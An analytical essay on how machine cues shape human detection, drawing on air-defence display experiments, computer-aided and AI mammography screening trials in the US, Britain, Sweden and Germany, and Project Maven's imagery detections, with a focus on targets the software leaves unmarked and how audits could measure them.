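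If the software marks most arrivals and few unchanged places, the absence of a mark makes a new launcher less likely. It does not change the odds of an old launcher relative to unchanged empty ground, because the software is equally likely to leave both unmarked. More accurate change detection therefore cannot correct the mistake of treating unmarked ground as clear.

Slow changes can go undetected in a similar way. If each comparison uses the previous week's image, a site may grow a little every week without the change ever exceeding the cut-off. Comparing the latest image with a much older one would help detect slow construction, but finding launchers that were there all along requires searching the latest image by itself.

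### Lists and markers in simulated air defence

Most experiments on change aids use maps of moving aircraft. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, had 35 people watch a simulated airspace containing about 50 aircraft and report important changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship or suddenly losing height. Each 15-minute session included an average of 36 such changes and five interruptions, when the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five displays.

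| Display | Result |
|---|---|
| Map only | Many misses and slow reports |
| Replay of the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed | No clear reduction in misses, and slower reports than with the map only |
| Replay with markers on changed aircraft | Fewer misses than with the map only |
| Markers that stayed on the map until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
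| Table listing each change, linked to the map | No misses, the fewest errors and the fastest reports |

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people with only the map missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions and 30% of the others. People with the table reported changes 57% faster than people with only the map. The replay did not help, even though people used it more than 30 times per session.

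Markers on the map showed people where to look, but people often still had to guess what had happened. A box on a satellite image could leave an analyst with the same problem unless the earlier image of the same spot is easy to see.

The simulator had a record of every important change and listed them all in the table, so people had none to find by themselves. The table's perfect score therefore doesn't show what happens when a change goes unmarked.

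The table was also less useful when people had other work to do. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students had to classify aircraft and defend a ship as well as notice changes, and 25 of them had a similar table. Those with the table missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with the table also let more aircraft hit the ship. The table recorded all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, though only 8 were critical. Students looked at it just 2.4% of the time.

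Eye tracking showed that students with the table more often failed to notice changes they had looked at. Vallières and colleagues suggest that the table overloaded them. In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to spot changes, and the table clearly reduced misses. The first experiment may have undercounted misses, because any timely action on a changed aircraft counted as noticing the change. Still, an analyst who has to write reports while checking changes might benefit less from a complete list than these specialised tests suggest.

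A more recent aid responds to where the person looks. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested it on 25 military students who supervised drones protecting a convoy. If a student had not looked at an important change within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a box. The students performed better with these cues than without them. Again, the important events were already defined in the simulator. With real satellite images, such a system could alert analysts only to changes that its software had detected.

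*Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) is the closest test of what happens to items that an aid makes less prominent. An imperfect algorithm dimmed the aircraft it rated as less threatening while 27 experienced US Navy personnel monitored the airspace. They responded to threats 25% faster than with an ordinary display, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they considered threatening. They did not fully trust the algorithm and spot-checked its ratings.

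This is encouraging, but a dimmed aircraft is still a distinct symbol on a map and takes little effort to check. An unmarked vehicle in a satellite image may look like a shed or a patch of shadow, and the analyst has to find it before checking it. An overall result could also hide worse performance on the few threats that the algorithm wrongly dimmed.

### Measuring what happens to unmarked changes

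User tests of change highlighting on satellite images are hard to find, and none of these experiments measured how often people find changes that an aid has left unmarked. A suitable test would give trained analysts pairs of real images taken at different sun angles and in different seasons. Each analyst would see some pairs with marks and others without, and half of the analysts would see any given pair with marks. The targets would include marked new launchers, unmarked new launchers, and launchers present in both images.

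The instructions would have to ask for every launcher in the later image, because an analyst asked only for changes would be right to ignore a launcher that was already in the earlier image. A second version of the experiment could ask only for changes, to show how much the wording of the task affects the search.

Most of the pairs should contain no launcher, since people search less thoroughly when targets are rare. Researchers should also record where analysts look, in which of the two images, and at what magnification. They can then tell whether an analyst who missed a change never looked at the vehicle or examined it in the later image without checking the earlier one.

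The test would need to be fairly large. With 24 analysts, and 20 unmarked arrivals per analyst in each condition, the estimated effect of the marks would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, even if analysts and scenes varied little. That is precise enough to detect a loss as large as the 32 points that Taib and colleagues found with mammograms. Measuring a loss of 4 to 7 points, as in the older mammography studies, would take about four times as many observations.

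## What clinical programmes found when cues came into routine use

A cancer missed in routine screening is found only through symptoms or a later scan, so researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a hit rate of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read every mammogram.

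Not every interval cancer is a miss. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and separate the cancers that had been overlooked from those that had shown only minimal signs or none. Conversely, a slow-growing cancer that a radiologist misses may not be found until the next screening, where finding it counts as a success.

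Cancers are so rare that measuring a change in misses takes very large groups. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer, and that cues lower the hit rate from 80% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, researchers would need about 220,000 women screened with cues and as many screened without. If the software marks 80% of cancers, only one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that it leaves unmarked. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the hit rate for those cancers would take nearly 400,000 women per group. Researchers would also have to run the software on the mammograms from the group without cues, to learn which cancers it would have left unmarked.

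### Older software in American practice

Early results were favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* cites a 2001 study in which Freer and Ulissey screened 12,860 women and found almost 20% more cancers with the software. Such studies compare each radiologist's decisions before and after seeing the marks, so they cannot show whether radiologists missed cancers on the first look because they expected marks to follow.

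Comparisons between mammograms read with and without software were less encouraging. In 2007, Joshua Fenton's team reported that using software increased false alarms and did not significantly change the hit rate, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). The team analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which began using software during the study. A later comparison covered 495,818 digital mammograms read with software and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists. In both studies, researchers followed the women for up to a year to find missed cancers.

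| Comparison | Hit rate without software | Hit rate with software | False alarm rate without software | False alarm rate with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after adoption, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| All 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| The 107 of them who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram at the seven facilities after they adopted the software, so the rise of 3.6 percentage points in the hit rate could easily be due to chance. The facilities found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms as before (4.20, compared with 4.15) but performed about 20% more biopsies. NEJM Clinician describes a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, in which the hit rate did not change and the false alarm rate rose from 8.1% to 8.6%.

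The last row of the table is the most worrying, because it compares the same radiologists with and without software. A stricter criterion that lowered their false alarm rate from 10.4% to 9.3% would by itself have lowered their hit rate only to about 88%. But these radiologists read only 46,000 mammograms without software, which would include about 225 cancers at the usual rate. The 6-point gap in hit rate therefore amounts to about 14 cancers. The radiologists may also have used the software at different facilities or for harder cases. The researchers advise caution about this result.

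On an optimistic estimate, the older software could reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, but a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to benefit from it.

### One reader with software against two without

In a British trial reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Fiona Gilbert's team compared one reader using software with two readers working without it. They recruited 31,057 women at three English centres, and about 28,000 of them had their mammograms read both ways, by different people. The pairs found 199 of the 227 known cancers, and the single readers found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women for further tests, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

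This result does not contradict the American ones, because the studies tested different things. The American studies mostly tested whether software helps a radiologist who would otherwise work without it, while the British trial tested whether software can replace a second reader. AuntMinnie reports that a second reader raises the number of cancers found by 4–14%. On that estimate, one British reader without software would have found about 175 to 191 of the 227 cancers, so the software may have added 7 to 23. The trial had no such reader, so it cannot confirm this. American radiologists also started from a higher recall rate, about one woman in ten, which was roughly three times the British share. They were already reporting many doubtful signs, so they had less to gain from a reminder.

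The British average combines kinds of cancer that the software marked correctly at very different rates. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* (2010) gives the rate for each kind. The counts cover 219 of the cancers and come from Yee's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* (2010).

| Main sign of the cancer | Marked by the software | Found by two readers | Found by one reader with software |
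|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium specks | 100% | 47 of 54 | 48 of 54 |
| Mass | 87% | 129 of 145 | 132 of 145 |
| Asymmetric density | 80% | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Distorted tissue | 50% | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The single readers did about as well as the pairs on the common signs, but they found only half of the cancers that showed up as distorted tissue. The software looks for a dense centre, which these cancers lack. A programme manager who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect this weakness.

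Whether the software caused the misses is less clear. A single reader without software might also have found only seven of the 14 cancers, because distorted tissue is hard to see and a second reader gets another chance to spot it. The numbers are also small. The comparison does show that software replaced the second reader well only for the signs it could detect.

### Deep-learning software in Sweden and Germany

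The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious places, but the radiologists were instructed to switch these marks on only at the end of their reading.

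Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing unless a radiologist judged the mammogram clear. In that case, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

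The German study, called PRAIM, did not assign women at random. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The German rates below are estimates that correct for this.

| | Sweden, without AI | Sweden, with AI | Germany, without AI | Germany, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
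| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 | 201,079 | 260,739 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 19 | 21 | 38 | 37 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 25.5% | 30.5% | 14.9% | 17.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 | Two per woman | Two per woman |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Both programmes found more cancers with AI, and neither recalled significantly more women. The Swedish radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The German programme found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, but 60% of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. In Sweden, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive.

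The Swedish benefit may have grown with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, an increase of 20%. The increase for the whole trial was 29%, which implies that radiologists found about 60% more cancers with AI among the last quarter of the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more. But the last quarter included only about 150 cancers, so chance could explain much of the change.

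*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the MASAI trial's interval cancer results in January 2026. MASAI was then the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out a 20% rise, which was the trial's main aim, but did not show that interval cancers fell.

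The hit rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But this increase overstates the reduction in misses. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding them raises the hit rate even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's hit rate would still have been 78.4%.

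### Sorting mammograms and marking them

The Swedish trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the marks, because the software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and showed them the score. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to shift the radiologists' criterion, making them less willing to recall women with low scores and more willing to recall women with high ones. In signal detection theory, the optimal criterion shifts this way when prevalence differs between groups.

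The difference in prevalence was probably very large. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version of the software on Norwegian mammograms. The software gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the same share applied in Sweden, radiologists found a cancer in about 8% of mammograms that scored 10 and in about 0.1% of the others. Sorting alone could therefore have helped radiologists by directing the second reader and the closest attention to the images that needed them.

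Radiologists had instructions to recall women with scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Two other programmes suggest that results depend on how radiologists and AI are combined. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did their first reading without seeing the AI's results, so cues could not change how they searched. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally works alone, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

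The effect of the marks is easier to see in Germany, because they appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram clear. They appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their decision for 1,077 of these women, 204 of whom had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the total estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

Some of these 204 cancers might have been found without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. The other radiologist could have found them, and a radiologist who expected no alert might have looked more carefully the first time. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

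### Cancers in mammograms tagged normal

The German study also separately counted the cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, which few programmes do. The software assessed the mammograms in both groups, so the counts can be compared. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the group without AI (23 per 100,000).

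If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists in the AI group missed about 16 cancers they would otherwise have found. The alerts led them to find as many as 204 additional cancers. The software would still easily meet the break-even condition, but those 16 women would have been worse off because of it.

The counts are too small to establish such a loss. A simple calculation puts the ratio between the two rates between about 0.3 and 1.0, so chance is only just an unlikely explanation. The figures are also not corrected for how radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. Some radiologists in the group without AI may have seen the tag in their list of cases, and many women in the AI group had a second radiologist who did not use the AI viewer. Both would make the tag's effect look smaller than it was.

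The recall rates give a further reason for doubt. If the tag had made radiologists more reluctant to report a cancer, they should also have recalled fewer women whose mammograms carried it, but they recalled slightly more (1.23% compared with 1.08%). A less thorough search could still explain the missing cancers, but so could a difference between the women in the two groups.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The researchers could not measure reading times for radiologists working without AI, so it is unclear whether the tag made them hurry or whether the tagged mammograms were just quicker to read.

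Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would happen if nobody read the tagged mammograms. Radiologists would read 57% fewer mammograms and still find 16.7% more cancers than without AI, compared with 17.6% more when they read everything. This small difference may understate how many cancers the filter would miss, because the estimate counts only cancers that radiologists found. The tagged mammograms may contain others that will later appear as interval cancers, and the 2- to 3-year follow-up should show how many.

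### How large a loss the averages could hide

Most of the laboratory experiments that found large losses of uncued targets put boxes on the image from the start. MASAI and PRAIM held the marks back until the radiologist had searched, an arrangement that reduced misses in Kunar's experiment. Their good results are therefore partly evidence for delaying the marks, and they do not refute the laboratory warnings about uncued targets.

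An average gain could also hide a large loss among low-scoring cancers. In the Norwegian data, 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10. If the Norwegian shares held in the Swedish group without AI, about 85 cancers there would have scored below 10, of which radiologists found 34. If AI support lowered the hit rate for these cancers by 32 percentage points, the drop that Taib and colleagues measured on a test set, radiologists would miss 27 more of them. If it also halved the 42 misses among cancers that scored 10, total misses would rise only from 93 to 99, or about 7%. The trial's result is compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

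This example is deliberately severe because it treats every cancer scoring below 10 as uncued, although those scoring 8 or 9 could also have marks, and assumes that every missed cancer surfaces within two years. A loss of 4 to 7 points, as in the older studies of the same readers, would add only three to six interval cancers, an increase too small for a trial of this size to detect.

In the Swedish trial, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), although they found more of most other kinds. These cancers are often faint on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues mention that the software may tend to give them low scores, but they cite an earlier study that does not support this. The difference could also be due to chance.

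Existing data allow a direct test. Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team is running the software on mammograms from the group without AI. The researchers can then compare how well radiologists read low-scoring mammograms with and without knowing the score. They will still have to separate the effect of knowing the score from the loss of the second reader, because a low score also meant one reader instead of two.

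## Military analysts confirming machine detections

In the Swedish and German screening programmes, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Armed forces, by contrast, collect far more imagery than their analysts can view, so an analyst may never look at an area unless software detects something there first.

The main public example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. Its detections feed the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows them on a map with other intelligence. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formally approved program in the defense budget, by the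 end of the fiscal year in September. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. People also use the platform to plan operations and order strikes, so many of its users are probably not imagery analysts.

### How a detection reaches the analyst

Detection software of this kind typically works in four steps:

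1. A model trained on labelled images searches each video frame or section of a satellite image. It gives every possible object a box, a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score.
2. The software hides boxes that score below a cut-off.
3. In video, it follows each remaining object from frame to frame, and another program can put the object's coordinates on a map.
4. A person accepts the detection, rejects it, corrects its label or passes it to somebody else.

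*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes yellow boxes that appear on live drone or satellite feeds. From a box, the user can compare available weapons, order a strike and watch the result. In a 2020 exercise described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program searched satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Because those soldiers were also studying the images themselves, they had some chance of finding a tank that the program missed, unlike someone who only works through a list of detections.

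Video gives the software repeated chances to detect a target. If it had a 20% chance of detecting a truck in each of ten independent glimpses, it would detect the truck at least once 89% of the time. But a truck under a camouflage net looks much the same in every glimpse, so the misses are not independent. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker who considers autonomous targeting effective where targets are not camouflaged. Unlike a tumour, an enemy can learn what a model misses and hide vehicles accordingly.

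The cut-off is useful only if the scores reflect the real chance that a detection is right. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental US Air Force model whose scores did not. Its first data came from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles, the model was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence implied 90%. Raising the cut-off would not have removed many of those errors, and an analyst who trusted the scores would have had little reason to question the detections.

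### What the published figures count

Few performance figures for military detection software are public, and they measure different things.

| Software or users | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's first field trial, 2017 | About 60%, then about 80% | Objects in drone video identified correctly |
| Maven in its early use | Over 50% wrong | Detections that were incorrect |
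| Experimental Air Force model, 2021 | About 25% | Correct answers with a new sensor and angle |
| Maven and soldiers, reported by Bloomberg in 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for soldiers | Tanks identified correctly |
| Maven in snow, same report | About 30% | Tanks identified correctly |
| Analysts using Maven's detections | 40% more in a year | Volume of imagery sorted |

The first two rows seem to conflict, but both could be true. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports the rise to 80% after six updates in about eight days. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. If software correctly identifies 80 of 100 real objects and also boxes 100 bushes and shadows, it finds 80% of the objects,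 but 56% of its boxes are wrong. Officials may also have described an unusually good week.

The Bloomberg comparison is between software alone and soldiers alone, so it does not show how well soldiers do when they check Maven's boxes. The percentages also do not show whether Maven failed to box the other 40% of tanks or boxed them with the wrong label. This matters because an analyst checking the boxes can correct a wrong label but has no cue to look for a tank that Maven did not box.

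These figures are also old. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that Maven's developers have retrained its models many times, and did so overnight in the early weeks of the war in Ukraine because the models were not adapted to snow or tanks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced Maven's image-detection models. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving them to "meet or exceed human detection" among the agency's achievements, but gives no numbers.

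Official figures from 2026 mainly measure output. Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. The 40% in the table, from Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, also measures output. Neither figure shows how many targets the software missed or how many of its detections were wrong.

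### What confirmation can repair

An analyst can remove false detections by checking every box the detector draws, but someone has to search the rest of the image to find objects the detector missed.

In this illustrative example, a day's satellite imagery consists of 50,000 small tiles, 200 of which contain one missile launcher each. The software draws at most one box per tile, and any box in a tile with a launcher is around the launcher. It boxes 60% of the launchers on clear ground and 30% of those in snow. The analyst looks only at boxes, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 2% of the false ones.

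| | Clear ground | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers with a box | 120 | 60 |
| False boxes | 1,000 | 500 |
| Launchers the analyst accepts | 108 | 54 |
| False boxes the analyst accepts | 20 | 10 |
| Share of accepted boxes that are correct | 84% | 84% |
| Launchers the analyst rejects | 12 | 6 |
| Launchers that never had a box | 80 | 140 |

On clear ground, an analyst's check raises the share of correct detections from 11% to 84%. But even a perfect analyst checking these detections could report only 120 of the 200 launchers. In snow, the analyst's reports are just as accurate as on clear ground, but the number of missed launchers rises from 92 to 146. A commander who received only the accepted detections might conclude that there were fewer launchers in the area.

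Analysts can also overlook missed objects when they correct a model's output. Government Executive describes analysts correcting objects that Maven had misclassified, which helped the model learn. But if the model draws no box around an object, the analyst has to notice the object and label it to correct the error. According to CSIS, a former Maven official says that language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. A launcher that was never detected would be missing from the data used in that later analysis.

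### Unviewed footage or lost search

Supporters of machine-first detection argue that without it, analysts still would not search all the imagery. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. People also miss things in the footage they do watch. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

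Modern War Institute (2026) argues for such software on grounds of scale and does not assume that algorithms are more accurate than people. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that an army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 in Iraq. However, that comparison covers the whole targeting process, and much of the labour saving may have come from faster communication rather than from detection.

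In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, proposes making automated detection the default and requiring analysts to justify any manual scanning. The paper cites radiology as a model, with machines making the first pass and doctors keeping responsibility for the diagnosis. But the large screening programmes did not let software decide which mammograms a person would see. Pierson's proposal is closer to first-reader use, in which analysts never see the images the software discards and so miss any targets in them.

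Critics worry that people will stop checking properly. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the speed of the process is now eroding the ability to cross-check. Probasco writes that army leaders want to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision and no time left to search elsewhere.

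These accounts mostly describe analysts accepting wrong detections. They are weaker evidence that analysts have stopped finding targets the machine did not box, because showing that would require knowing how much ground the analysts searched before they had machine detections and what they found there.

In the clear-ground example, even mediocre software is a great help compared with searching without it. People who searched without software and found 84% of the launchers they looked for would have to view about 64% of the tiles to match the 108 launchers found by checking boxes. If they viewed only 10% of the tiles, chosen at random, they would find about 17.

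In practice, analysts watch known bases, roads and storage sites rather than choosing tiles at random. If the 10% of tiles they chose contained half of the launchers, they would find 84 without software. That is fewer than 108, but more than the 54 found by checking boxes in snow, assuming that snow did not also affect the analysts. An organisation that replaced this search with box-checking would therefore lose targets in snow, and the loss would not show up in its accuracy figures.

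Both arguments can be right, but for different areas. If analysts fully searched the priority tiles and checked only the software's boxes everywhere else, they would find about 138 launchers on clear ground and 111 in snow. These figures assume that analysts would search the priority tiles as carefully as they would without software, but the experiments on uncued targets give reason to doubt this.

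### Auditing what the software left unmarked

Inquiries after strikes are unlikely to reveal this kind of loss, because they begin with something that was hit, and a launcher that nobody reported would not prompt one. In February 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed over 170 people. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, The New York Times reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible, and critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, instead points to a missed database note identifying the building as a school. On that account, the failure concerned information about a known building, and checking a box on an image might not have prevented it.

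Auditors could measure such misses by searching a random sample of unmarked imagery. On clear ground in the example, 48,880 tiles have no box, and one in 611 of them contains a launcher. A sample of 5,000 tiles would take about 42 hours to search at 30 seconds per tile and would contain about eight launchers. If the auditors found all eight and rechecked the rejected boxes, they could estimate the software's hit rate at about 61%, with a 95% interval from roughly 44% to 78%. This interval is wide, but it excludes 90%, so operators who believed the software was finding 90% of launchers would learn that they had overestimated it. Repeating the audit in snow, forest and cities would show where the software fails most.

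Auditors miss rare targets too. If they found only 70% of the launchers in the sample, they would estimate the hit rate at about 68%. Having two people search each tile independently would help, as would adding tiles with known targets to measure how many the auditors miss. Sampling places that scored just below the cut-off would turn up more targets per hour, but the audit would still need a random sample of the rest to detect launchers that the model scored close to zero.

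Two other methods avoid searching so much empty ground. An army could park real vehicles at recorded places and check which ones the software boxed and which ones analysts reported. When another source reveals a launcher, auditors could re-examine earlier images, much as radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, to determine whether the launcher was visible and, if so, whether the software missed it or an analyst rejected it.

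Only a comparison of the same scenes with and without boxes can show whether boxes make analysts search less carefully, so none of these audits would show it.

Published audits of unmarked military imagery are hard to find. NGA (2024) announced a pilot scheme to accredit detection models, but the scheme evaluates how developers build and test a model, not what the model misses in use. Pierson writes that there is little doctrine on confidence scores or auditability. The Pentagon's independent test office may have little capacity to fill the gap. According to Legis1 (2026), the Government Accountability Office found that the test office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee and too few staff to do the independent assessments that Congress relies on.

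Secret audits may exist. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. There is good reason to classify some results, since an enemy who knew the conditions in which a model fails would know how to hide. But an agency could disclose how much unmarked imagery it checks, and how often, without revealing those conditions.
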